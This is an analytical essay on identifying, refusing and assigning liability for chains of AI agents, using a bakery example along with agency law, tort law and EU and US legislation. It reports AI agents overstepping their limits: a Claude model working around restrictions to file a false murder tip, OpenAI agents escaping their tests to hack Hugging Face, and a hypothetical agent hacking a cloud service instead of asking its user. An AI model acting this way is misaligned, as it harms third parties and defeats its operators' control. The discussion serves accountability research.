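Until researchers run such tests, outsiders can't count on a long chain of agents to treat them well, so it matters whether they can protect themselves, and how far. They would want to know that they are dealing with an agent, whom it represents and what it is allowed to do. They would also want to be able to refuse, and to have somewhere to complain. The bakery's flour supplier could get all of this, because the negotiating agent writes to it. The rival bakery and the employee whose number the agent stored never hear from the agent, so they can't refuse anything and can only complain afterwards, if they find out.

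### Telling an agent from a person

On 18 July 2026, the Philadelphia police received a false tip about unsolved murders through their website, written by Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. The model claimed to recall seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. It was being tested at the time, and the test involved making up and performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they didn't prohibit submitting forms.

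The tip landed in a spam folder and never reached homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. Faster reporting could have saved nine days at most, because for the first 72 days nobody knew there was anything to report. The police had the tip all that time, but UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip* recounts that the model had left the name and contact fields blank, and nothing in the text showed that a model had written it.

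According to PhillyVoice's *Anthropic AI model submitted false tip about a homicide case* (2026), the website collects anonymous tips, and a person vets each one before investigators follow up. So the police didn't need the sender's name. A label showing that a program had written the tip would have been enough, because the program could not have seen anyone in the street.

Anthropic disclosed other incidents in the same report. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes one in which Anthropic's model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before that step. UA.News relays a New York Times report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form. Anthropic says the incidents had minimal real-world impact and attributes most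 of them to "persistence", its term for Claude working around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task as given. Anthropic has cut off internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its safeguards are reliable.

The tip was easier to trace because one company ran the agent and had the records. In the bakery's chain, three firms each have part of the record. The agents can recognise each other from their Agent Cards, but the supplier gets an ordinary email from the last agent. If the negotiating firm doesn't label its messages, the supplier gets no warning, however open the other two firms are.

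### What a credential proves

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose *authenticated delegation*, which would let an outsider verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has given it the necessary permissions. Their design builds on OAuth and its extension OpenID Connect, which websites use to confirm who someone is. An identity provider registers both the user and the agent. The user then signs a delegation token that refers to both registrations and states what the agent may do and until when. At present, an agent may simply name itself in the text its software sends to a website, which South and colleagues consider too hard to verify.

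A credential that states an agent's limits could also protect people who take no part in the exchange. In one example, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had a physician's abilities and gives it all the patient records, including a specialist's video. The agent can only process text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video, and the physician may choose the wrong treatment. If the credential had stated this limit, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

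The basic design links one user to one agent. It would work well if the purchasing agent wrote to the flour supplier itself, but in the bakery's story the negotiating agent does:

| What the supplier may ask | If the purchasing agent writes | If the negotiating agent writes |
|---|---|---|
| Is this an AI agent? | Its registration confirms it | Its own firm's registration can confirm it |
| Whom does it represent? | The bakery owner | Unclear, because the owner's token names a different agent |
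| May it accept this price? | The owner's token answers this | Only a signed record of every step could answer this |
| Is another agent doing the work? | The token can't show this | Nor can a signed record |

The owner can't sign a token for the negotiating agent, because she doesn't know it exists. Each firm could sign for the next, as with the combined certificates described earlier, and the supplier could then check the whole path, but the path would include only the parties that signed. If the negotiating agent passes the supplier's messages to an unregistered helper and sends the helper's replies as its own, every signature will still be valid.

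A valid identity doesn't prove which program is using it, either. South and colleagues discuss attackers who attach a legitimate agent's identity to their own programs. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) add that an owner could register one model and later swap in another. They propose detecting this by comparing the agent's behaviour with a registered profile. The supplier may not need to know which program wrote a message if it knows which firm is responsible for it.

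### Privacy, and names that come out only after harm

Identifying an agent can weaken its principal's bargaining position. If the owner's token shows that her agent can spend up to $400 a week, a supplier who reads it has little reason to accept $375. South and colleagues suggest that a token could also summarise the agent's goal, which might reveal how badly the bakery needs an early delivery. One remedy they discuss is selective disclosure, in which the agent shows only the facts the other side needs. The supplier might learn that the agent is authorised to accept this order without learning its spending limit.

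The identity provider is a further risk, because it may learn which businesses the bakery deals with whenever one of them checks a token. South and colleagues acknowledge that their design concentrates this risk and could entrench large identity providers, but they argue that even an imperfect system would improve security. Giving the agent a different pseudonym for each service would solve part of the problem, because two mills couldn't tell that they were dealing with the same bakery. But it would also keep them from discovering that the same agent had lied to them both.

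Any pedestrian can write down a car's number plate, but connecting it to a name requires the register. An identity provider could keep a similar register for agents, much like the bank that certifies anonymous orders in the earlier example. An agent's owner would have to trust whoever decides what counts as evidence of harm.

This arrangement depends on someone noticing the harm in time. Suppose each firm in the bakery's chain deletes its records after 30 days and takes two weeks to answer a complaint. On day 7, the supplier's employee finds out that the negotiating firm has her private number, and asks who wanted it. The firm names the sourcing firm on day 21. The sourcing firm answers her on day 35, five days after deleting the record that led to the bakery. A rule that the first complaint freezes the records of the whole chain would have preserved that record, if each firm passed the notice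 on at once. The rule would not have helped in a case like Philadelphia's, where nobody noticed for the first 72 days.

Ramil and colleagues propose tying collateral to an agent's actions in advance, so an outsider might receive compensation without learning who the principal is. The collateral also makes it harder for the owner to disown those actions. But it can't get the employee's number deleted, which is what she wants from the firm.

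### When a site refuses its customer's agent

A business that recognises an agent may want to turn it away, even if one of its customers sent it. For example, the AI company Perplexity makes Comet, a browser whose assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon told Perplexity to stop and sued it in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law. Amazon claimed that Perplexity had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*.

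Amazon had a strong precedent for shutting out Comet's assistant. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit appeals court let a platform shut out another company even though users had willingly given that company their credentials. In March 2026, a district judge temporarily barred the assistant from Amazon's store.

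On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban. Its reasoning depended on how Comet works, which Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* describes. The customer's browser connects to Amazon. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions for navigating the site. On the evidence before the court, Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary customers to criminal liability.

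The ruling leaves much undecided. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, quotes a footnote under which Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. The appeals court let its decision stand in September. Amazon then filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that on 1 December the district judge narrowed the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed.

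Amazon argues that apps that buy from other businesses should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. It compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which order from restaurants. It also cites security risks and complains that agents bypass the personalised pages it built for customers. The News/Media Alliance (2026), a publishers' trade group, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

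Perplexity answers that people should be free to choose whatever AI they want. The customer has an Amazon account, is entitled to shop there and has picked a tool for the job. It also suspects Amazon's motives, since agents "don't have eyeballs to see the pervasive advertising", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. The ACLU's *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), which the Knight First Amendment Institute joined, supported Perplexity, as did the digital-rights group EFF. The appeals court was sympathetic, writing that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

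Goldman sees no easy answer to the dispute. If every website can make its preferences legally binding, people will risk liability when they visit a page without first checking whether they're allowed to. But website operators need some power to keep out hostile traffic, and Amazon had made its wishes clear. Goldman expects operators to claim more of this power than they need.

Amazon seems to have a stronger claim to know when it is dealing with an agent than to refuse one. A customer loses little when her agent identifies itself, but a refusal takes away a tool that she may like precisely because it ignores advertisements. However, an agent that identifies itself is also easier to block. In September, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing, but developers have a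 strong reason not to identify an agent that they expect sites to block. A fairer rule might require agents to identify themselves and let large sites exclude them only for reasons such as fraud or overload. A small business, such as a mill with one order clerk, could still reasonably insist on phone calls.

A delegation chain makes refusal harder in practice, though it may strengthen the legal case for refusing. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system itself. If the negotiating firm's server connects directly to the supplier's ordering site, that firm may be the one entering it, and the reasoning that protected Perplexity may not apply. But if the supplier blocks that firm, the sourcing agent can hire another, and the supplier would have to recognise the same job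 under a different firm's name to keep refusing it. Terms of service don't help much, because the supplier may not know which customer broke them.

### Somewhere to complain

In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined whether public descriptions of agent systems show how anyone could stop, correct or challenge an agent's actions. They collected 63 documents published since 2020, choosing ones with enough detail about how a system controls its agents. Forty-six were research papers, and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. One person coded whether each document clearly described a function, partially described it, left it unclear or made its absence apparent. A way to challenge an action counted as clear only if it led to a review or remedy, so a feedback form alone wasn't enough.

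| What the document describes | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools through which the agent acts | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| A record of what it did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| Effects on third parties | 30 | 15 | 18 | 0 |
| A check before a consequential action | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent check of the result | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| A way to undo or repair the effects | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
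| A way to challenge the action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three of the rows add up to 62, because the coder judged the question not applicable to one document.)

Nearly half of the documents that Shi and DiFranzo studied clearly showed effects on third parties, but those third parties rarely had notice, a recognised right to object or a way to challenge the act. The only clear way to challenge an action came from a general work on designing AI that people can contest, which did not describe a working agent system. As a rough check, Shi and DiFranzo also searched the texts for related words. Terms about tools and records had an average hit rate of 0.49, compared with 0.11 for terms about checks, repair and appeals.

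The sample doesn't represent all agent systems, and no second person checked the coding. A paper about a coding agent also wouldn't normally need to describe a complaints procedure. The companies may have unpublished procedures, so the study can't show how many systems lack one, although an unpublished procedure is of little use to a stranger who needs it.

Shi and DiFranzo think an affected outsider may need only a few facts: what the agent did that involved her, what authority it claimed, which organisation is responsible and how to get a correction. They recommend giving each action an identifier that she can quote. If a booking agent cancels another traveller's ticket, that traveller could then dispute the cancellation without seeing the original request. If the request passed through agents at three firms, the firms would have to use the same identifier or be able to match their own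 identifiers to each other's.

They don't recommend recording everything, because complete logs expose the private data of workers and customers. The supplier's employee would be worse off if all three firms kept full transcripts, since each might then have her number.

### Must there be someone answerable?

These cases suggest that an arrangement of agents is permissible only if the people it affects can identify someone who has to answer for it. The argument is that anyone affected by an act should be able to ask for an explanation, a correction or an end to it, which she can't do if she can't find anyone to ask. When a human buyer calls the supplier's employee on her private number, she can at least ask him where he got it. A chain of agents that hides everyone behind it takes away her chance to ask, and the principals can't give that up on her behalf.

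The rule is too strict for some anonymous agents. It forbids an agent from anonymously reading a mill's public price list once, although this costs the mill only a tiny fraction of a cent in electricity and gives it no grounds for complaint. It also forbids a mill worker's agent from anonymously warning bakeries that a batch of flour is contaminated. The warning may prevent an illness, and the worker might not send it if she had to give her name.

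A defender of the rule could reply that nobody knows beforehand which agents will turn out to be harmless. Anthropic presumably didn't expect its web page test to produce a false murder tip. One anonymous visit to a price list does no harm, but a hundred thousand in a night could bring the site down. This is a good reason to make agents traceable after harm, through a register like the one for number plates, but not to disclose a name in advance to everyone affected.

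Even a register might frighten the worker out of sending her warning. The bakeries that would receive it have another protection, because they can have the flour tested. Similarly, the Philadelphia police can accept anonymous tips because they treat each one as a lead to check. Anonymity is easier to accept when the recipient can check a message easily and loses little by ignoring it. It would be harder to accept if the false tip had named an innocent neighbour, because checking it could bring detectives to his door.

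"Affected" is also too broad a word for the rule. If the rival bakery's owner lost her Monday slot to ordinary competition, nobody owes her the winner's name, and she might use it to retaliate. If the negotiating agent lied about her finances, she has a claim to an answer. But she can't tell which of these happened without asking. Someone else, such as the supplier, could search the agent's messages and tell her whether they mention her, without revealing who sent them.

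A more defensible rule would require that anyone who plausibly complains of being wronged can reach someone able to investigate and put things right, unless those at risk can easily protect themselves. That person need not be the principal. In a chain of delegation, the firm whose agent contacted the outsider or collected her data is usually the easiest to find, so it could take the complaint first and pass it up if necessary. Having someone to answer for an act wouldn't make the act acceptable; the July break-in was wrong even though Hugging Face could identify OpenAI as the company behind it.

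Under this rule, the employee could write to the negotiating firm and have her number deleted, even if she had never heard of the bakery. She would first have to learn that the firm has it, so the firm would need to tell her. It should be able to reach her easily at that number.

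## Who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm

The firm that takes the employee's complaint can delete her number, but by then someone may have used it to cheat her out of money. Suppose a man posing as a courier asks the negotiating agent whom to call about Monday's flour, and the agent sends him the private number it has stored. He calls the employee, pretends to be from her bank and tricks her out of $100. She wants to recover the money from the bakery, the sourcing firm or the negotiating firm, which all had a part in the chain, or from one of the other companies that built the software.

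### What agency law gives the supplier

Agency law protects outsiders mainly when they make a deal. Riedl and Desai explain why it has to: if a principal could keep the good deals and disown the bad ones, people would stop trading with agents. Suppose the bakery still used a human buyer. A mill that sold him flour could rely on these rules:

| Rule | When it applies | Whom the mill can pursue | Must the agent be a legal person? |
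|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | The owner's words or conduct made the buyer look authorised | The bakery | No, because the rule depends on what the owner did |
| Undisclosed principal | The buyer never mentioned that he was buying for someone | The buyer, and usually the bakery too once the mill learns of it | Yes, because the mill needs someone to sue |
| Implied promise of authority | The buyer claimed an authority he didn't have, and the bakery isn't bound | The buyer, for the mill's loss | Yes, for the same reason |

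A job title, a business card or an email signature can be enough to create apparent authority. If the bakery's owner had privately told her buyer to spend at most $400 and he signed for $430, the mill could make the bakery pay the full $430, and the bakery could recover the extra $30 from him. A buyer who told the mill he was buying for the bakery and kept to his instructions would owe the mill nothing.

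A program can't take the buyer's place in the last two rows, because nobody can sue it. American agency law treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it, according to *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the US law firm Dickinson Wright. So if the purchasing agent orders directly from the mill, the mill's claim is against the agent's owner. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, lets electronic agents make binding contracts that no human has reviewed. The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes a Canadian case with a similar result. Air Canada's chatbot had given a traveller wrong information about a bereavement discount, and the tribunal ordered the airline to pay despite its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

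Riedl and Desai point out that the threat of penalties, which helps keep human agents within their authority, has no effect on software. Payment systems partly make up for this. A seller can insist on a card, and the card company can often reverse a purchase that the customer says her agent wasn't authorised to make.

In the bakery's chain, the negotiating firm is a company, so it can take the human buyer's place. If its agent orders flour without mentioning a client, the mill can bill the firm. If the agent falsely claims to be buying for the bakery, the firm may owe the mill its loss. Apparent authority is less useful in a long chain, because the mill has heard only from a firm the owner doesn't know and nothing from the owner herself.

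A binding deal may also be a mistaken one. Suppose the negotiating agent offers $4,000 for a week's flour instead of $400, and the mill's program accepts. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes a similar case, *Quoine v B2C2*. After a technical fault, a trading program sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The buyer's side wanted the trades reversed, which depended on whether the seller had known about the mistake. The majority of the court considered what the seller's programmer knew when he wrote the program, and let the trades stand. A dissenting judge would have asked whether any reasonable trader who saw the price would have recognised an error. The majority's approach suits a program that follows fixed rules, but it is an open question whether it suits an AI agent, which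 can make choices its programmer never considered.

None of this helps the employee, who made no deal with anyone. Her claim falls under tort law, which covers wrongs outside contracts.

### Paying for someone else's carelessness

Under *vicarious liability*, an employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer was careful. If a clerk at the negotiating firm had carelessly given out the number, the firm would be liable. An AI agent isn't an employee, but treating it as the firm's tool has much the same result, because the firm is then responsible for how it set up and used the agent.

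Liability is harder to establish at the next step up the chain, because courts in common-law countries don't usually make a client pay for the carelessness of an independent contractor. If the bakery hires a courier company whose driver hits a cyclist, the cyclist claims against the courier company. The sourcing firm would argue that the negotiating firm was an independent contractor, and the owner would say the same of the sourcing firm.

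The main exception is a *non-delegable duty*, which a person can hire someone else to perform but remains liable for if it is performed badly. In *Maloney v. Rath*, a driver had paid a garage to overhaul her brakes. They failed about three months later because the garage had done the job badly, and she hit another car. In 1968 the California Supreme Court held her liable although she had not been careless, and left her to seek the money from the garage. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that a school authority had such a duty towards a pupil who was seriously injured during a swimming lesson run by a contractor.

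Such a duty would suit chains of agents well, because adding another firm doesn't weaken it. If the owner had a non-delegable duty to keep strangers' private data safe while her agents bought flour, she would owe the employee $100 whether the chain had two firms or ten. But courts recognise these duties selectively, mostly where the work is dangerous, as it is with brakes, or where the victim depends on the defendant's care. A judge might well decide that ordering flour doesn't qualify, and that a shopkeeper who has never heard of the negotiating firm shouldn't have to pay for the harm it causes.

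### Three doctrines and one phone number

In a June 2026 post on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog, Anita Srinivasan argues that the law on AI liability assumes one person using one system from an identifiable developer. When an agent picks other companies' agents while it works, no human has chosen the combination that caused the harm. She thinks this strains three legal doctrines, and the employee's claim can test each of them.

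*Component parts.* In product liability law, the maker of a part is liable if the part itself is defective, and the maker of the finished product is liable for the whole. Srinivasan objects that this rule assumes someone selected fixed parts beforehand. The purchasing agent chose the sourcing agent during the job, and the sourcing agent chose the negotiating agent, so it is unclear whether the purchasing agent's developer "assembled" anything. A court might not need to settle that question for the phone number, because an agent that gives private numbers to anyone who claims to be a courier is arguably defective by itself, and the employee could pursue that agent's maker.

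The doctrine is harder to apply when every part works as designed. Suppose the negotiating agent had given the private number only to the sourcing agent and labelled it "contact for approvals". The sourcing agent publishes such contacts on a page for couriers, because its clients normally give it office numbers. Neither agent would have exposed a private number on its own, and no company designed the combination.

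Srinivasan writes that employer liability requires a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and that the line of authorisation breaks when agents hire each other across companies. That is stricter than the rule courts generally apply, which asks whether an act fell within the employee's job and can make an employer liable even for something it had forbidden. But even the usual rule doesn't reach far up the bakery's chain, because the negotiating firm isn't anyone's employee.

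When several parties' wrongs combine to cause one harm, the law of joint wrongdoing lets the victim pursue them together. Srinivasan objects that a court may lack the evidence to divide the blame. The negotiating firm might say that the sourcing agent told it to find a personal contact, while the sourcing firm says it asked only for the sales manager's name. Without a record of the message between them, the court can't tell who is right.

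This last problem seems the most serious in practice, though its severity depends on the rule for dividing the loss. If each firm owes the employee only its own share, she has to prove how large each share is. If each is liable for the whole loss, she has to show that a firm's wrong contributed to the harm, and the firms can dispute their shares after she is paid.

Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require a record at every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. She also wants an identity standard that ties each agent to a developer. Much of the technology exists or is in development, and she thinks what is missing is a law that requires its use.

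She leaves the final allocation to legislators, but one of her suggestions is to presume that the developer of the orchestrating agent is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. In the bakery's case, that would probably be the company that built the purchasing agent, which is likely to be easy to find and able to pay. But that company is two steps from the leak, and the sourcing agent did some orchestrating too, so the firms could argue for a long time over whom the presumption covers.

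### Can courts stretch negligence law?

A sceptic could reply that courts can apply ordinary negligence law to chains of agents, as they have to new machines and long supply chains. A claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, breached it and thereby caused a foreseeable kind of loss. A majority of IMDA's working group, which had more than 20 members from government, universities, law firms and industry, thought that the common law could handle many cases, though it might need some adapting.

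The group tested its views on an imaginary case close to the employee's. Alice has a personal assistant agent from Company Y and tells it to sign her up for a class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document hosted by a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks into the company's servers, disrupts the service and accidentally makes other customers' documents public. Some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. Alice had told the agent to ask before taking any high-impact action. Its written reasoning shows that it considered asking her, but concluded that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

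The victims would first struggle to establish a duty of care. Harm to outsiders was foreseeable, but Singapore's courts also require a close enough relationship between the parties, and Company Y had no particular connection with the cloud company's other customers. A duty to them would amount almost to a duty to everyone. Members who favoured recognising a duty argued that companies designing agents for use at a huge scale should expect to affect strangers.

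Foreseeability is less of an obstacle to liability than it looks, because a defendant can generally be liable if the type of harm was foreseeable, even if the exact way it came about was not. In the group's example, a company that runs a trading agent may not foresee that the agent will steal from other users' accounts, but can certainly foresee that it may lose people money. Some members went further and said that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so everyone who uses one accepts the risk. That argument is too broad, because if "something unexpected" counted as a type of harm, every harm would be foreseeable.

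In the employee's case, the reply works well against the negotiating firm. Its agent looks up people and writes to strangers, so a leak of contact details is about the most predictable failure. The firm could have blocked its agent from storing private numbers or giving them out. The claim against the sourcing firm is weaker, but the employee might show that it hired a negotiator without asking how it handles personal data. The owner asked for flour by six o'clock, which is hard to call careless. Negligence law would therefore need little extension to cover the negotiating firm, more to cover the sourcing firm, and more still to cover the owner.

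Proof is a separate difficulty. Some members of the group considered it an ordinary problem that courts could handle as they do elsewhere. Others thought AI made proof exceptionally difficult, because a fault may lie in training data that no outsider can inspect, and an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. The group also accepted that the hack in Alice's case could have happened even if everyone involved had taken reasonable care. Negligence law would then leave the loss with the victims.

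### The law in December 2026

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The enacted section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, still allows other defences, and a defendant may bring evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The negotiating firm therefore couldn't blame its agent, but it and the sourcing firm could blame each other. Srinivasan criticises the statute for not settling which company pays when three companies' systems interact.

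The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the link, a court must presume it once the injured person shows that it is likely. If a firm withholds evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose, the court must presume that its product was defective.

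Several of its rules suit chains of agents. Firms liable for the same damage are liable *jointly and severally*, so the victim can claim the whole amount from any of them, and the firm that pays can then seek money from the others. No contract can limit what a firm owes the victim, and the firm owes the same amount even if an outsider contributed to the harm.

Whether the maker of the purchasing agent is liable for the sourcing agent depends on control. A manufacturer is liable for a defective component that it integrated or agreed to have integrated. In the Directive's example, the maker of a television that promises a video app is liable for the app, even though the buyer has to download it from another company. But a manufacturer hasn't agreed to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to forbid it. A purchasing agent that can contact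 any agent using a common protocol looks more like this second case. Its maker may therefore be less liable for other agents when the purchasing agent chooses them more freely.

The employee would get little from the Directive anyway. It covers death, injury, property damage and the loss of private data files, but not privacy infringements or purely financial losses by themselves. If the negotiating agent had wiped the family photos from her phone, she might have a claim. For the leak of her phone number, she would also need to show a covered harm, such as medically recognised psychological harm from a stream of threatening calls. The Directive doesn't cover the rival bakery's lost sales either.

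If she lives in the EU, its General Data Protection Regulation fits her case much better, and the Directive does not affect claims under it. Article 82 of the Regulation covers both financial and non-financial harm from unlawful processing. If several firms are responsible for damage from the same processing, each is liable to her for the full amount. The negotiating firm is the obvious defendant because it collected and disclosed the number. The bakery never knew about the number, so it probably would not count as responsible.

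Bills before the US Congress address narrower problems. One is the AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, operators would be liable under the federal anti-hacking law if they knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards. Federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them.

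The bill addresses a real gap, because hacking laws generally require intention or knowledge, and Dickinson Wright notes that either is hard to show when a company didn't know what its agent was doing. But the bill would not help the employee, since the negotiating agent found her number on a public page. It may also be unclear who counts as an operator in a chain. If the negotiating agent did hack the mill, the negotiating firm would clearly count as its operator, but the sourcing firm that hired it might not.

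Another bill, the AI AGENT Act, deals with delegation directly. Senator Mark Warner introduced it on 21 July 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm. The draft he circulated in June would have barred providers from handing authority to other agents without the user's specific consent and required them to keep records the user could review, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. The bakery owner would then have known about the negotiating firm, which might have helped the employee trace it, but the duties protect users, not the people their agents deal with.

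Singapore has so far made no new law on the subject. IMDA's paper recommends no specific policy and notes that the country's product liability rules are narrow and don't cover losses from AI.

The largest test in court concerns the July break-in at Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for unfair competition and public nuisance, a harm to the community at large. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he accuses OpenAI of failing to secure and monitor its tests and of missing signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI answered that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state wants a judge to order changes in how the company works and make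 it give up profits from risky practices.

The state also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports. The complaint mentions more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents. If 80 incidents each counted as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities being sued, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for a company of that size. A court could count violations very differently, but the requested orders to change OpenAI's practices probably matter more. No court has ruled yet. Even a win for the state would not settle who is liable when different parties run the agents in a chain, because OpenAI ran all of these agents itself.

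### Terms that send the bill to the customer

Lawmakers are considering making AI companies pay, but Dickinson Wright reports that a major provider's updated commercial terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. If the bakery's purchasing agent came with such terms, the owner would have agreed to cover losses she cannot foresee or prevent.

The employee didn't sign those terms, so they can't take away her claim against the provider. They matter when the companies later divide the damages, because the provider can rely on them if the owner asks it to contribute. A more aggressive clause would make the owner repay whatever the provider has to pay outsiders. IMDA's group worried that if every company in the chain can disclaim responsibility, the whole risk ends up with the person who has the least bargaining power. Several countries, including Singapore, limit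 such terms. The group also suggested that a user learns very little about which risks she is taking on from a general warning that agents may act unexpectedly.

Under an exception in the European Union's Directive, a manufacturer can agree not to seek money from a small or very small software company whose component caused the damage. The victim can still claim from both. A similar rule would let a start-up sell a negotiating agent without risking ruin from a large customer's claim, as long as the customer can bear the loss.

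### One loss under four rules

Return to the employee's $100. Suppose a court with complete records would put 10% of the responsibility on the bakery, for telling its agent to get the early slot by any means, 30% on the sourcing firm, for hiring a negotiator without checking how it handled data, and 60% on the negotiating firm. The law could then make the owner pay as first principal, make the firm whose agent acted pay, make all three jointly liable, or make each pay only its share. This is what the employee would receive:

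| Rule | All three can pay and she can find them | The negotiating firm is bankrupt or has vanished | She can find only the negotiating firm, which can pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first principal pays | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| The firm whose agent acted pays | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| All are jointly liable | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| Each pays its causal share | $100 | $40 | $60 |

Joint liability is the only rule under which she recovers her full loss in every column, because she needs to find only one firm that can pay. It also lets her make one claim instead of three. If each claim costs her $30 in fees and time, one claim for the whole sum leaves her with $70, while three claims for causal shares leave her with $10. She might not pursue a small loss either way, and IMDA's group suggested quicker and simpler ways to settle consumers' disputes about AI.

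A liability rule also affects how firms arrange their chains. Suppose the sourcing firm can either negotiate with the mill itself or hire a shell company that has no money. If it does the work itself, it takes over the negotiator's share, which brings its own to 90%. The same leak then costs it the following:

| Rule | It negotiates itself | It hires an empty shell | Who bears the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
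| The first principal pays | $0 | $0 | Nobody |
| The firm whose agent acted pays | $100 | $0 | The employee loses $100 |
| All are jointly liable | $90 | $75 | The bakery pays $15 more |
| Each pays its causal share | $90 | $30 | The employee loses $60 |

When only the last firm pays, adding a shell company with no assets to the end of the chain removes the whole liability. This could also change which negotiators get hired, because shells could undercut careful firms. If one job in twenty ended in a leak like this, a negotiating firm that expected to pay for its mistakes would have to add $5 to the price of every job, and a shell wouldn't. Dividing liability by causal share weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

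If the first principal has to pay, firms lower down gain nothing from a longer chain. But they also have little reason to be careful unless the owner can make them repay her, and the provider's terms may prevent that. The chain can also grow at the top. A supermarket company could set up a subsidiary with no money as the first principal, and the employee would then have a valid claim against a company that couldn't pay it.

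The $15 in the row for joint liability comes from how the firms share the shell's unpaid $60. In the table, the bakery and the sourcing firm split it in proportion to their own shares, 10 to 30, so the bakery pays $25 in all and the sourcing firm $75. The sourcing firm has gained $15 at the bakery's expense by hiring someone who couldn't pay. A small change, making each firm cover any share that the firm it hired can't pay, removes the gain. The sourcing firm would then pay $90 either way and the bakery $10, so the sourcing firm would have good reason to check whether its negotiator has money or insurance. This rule resembles the liability firebreak that Tomašev and colleagues propose, in which an agent takes on responsibility for everything further down the chain.

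A drawback of joint liability is that the owner would owe the full $100 if both of the other firms went bankrupt, even though a court had put only a tenth of the responsibility on her. If the loss were $100,000, that could close the bakery. Members of IMDA's group who opposed strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, raised the related concerns that open-ended liability may keep firms from offering useful agents, and that a company that tested its agent thoroughly would owe victims as much as one that hadn't. The second concern is weaker if the firms later divide the bill according to fault, because the careful company then gets most of its money back, provided the careless one is still in business.

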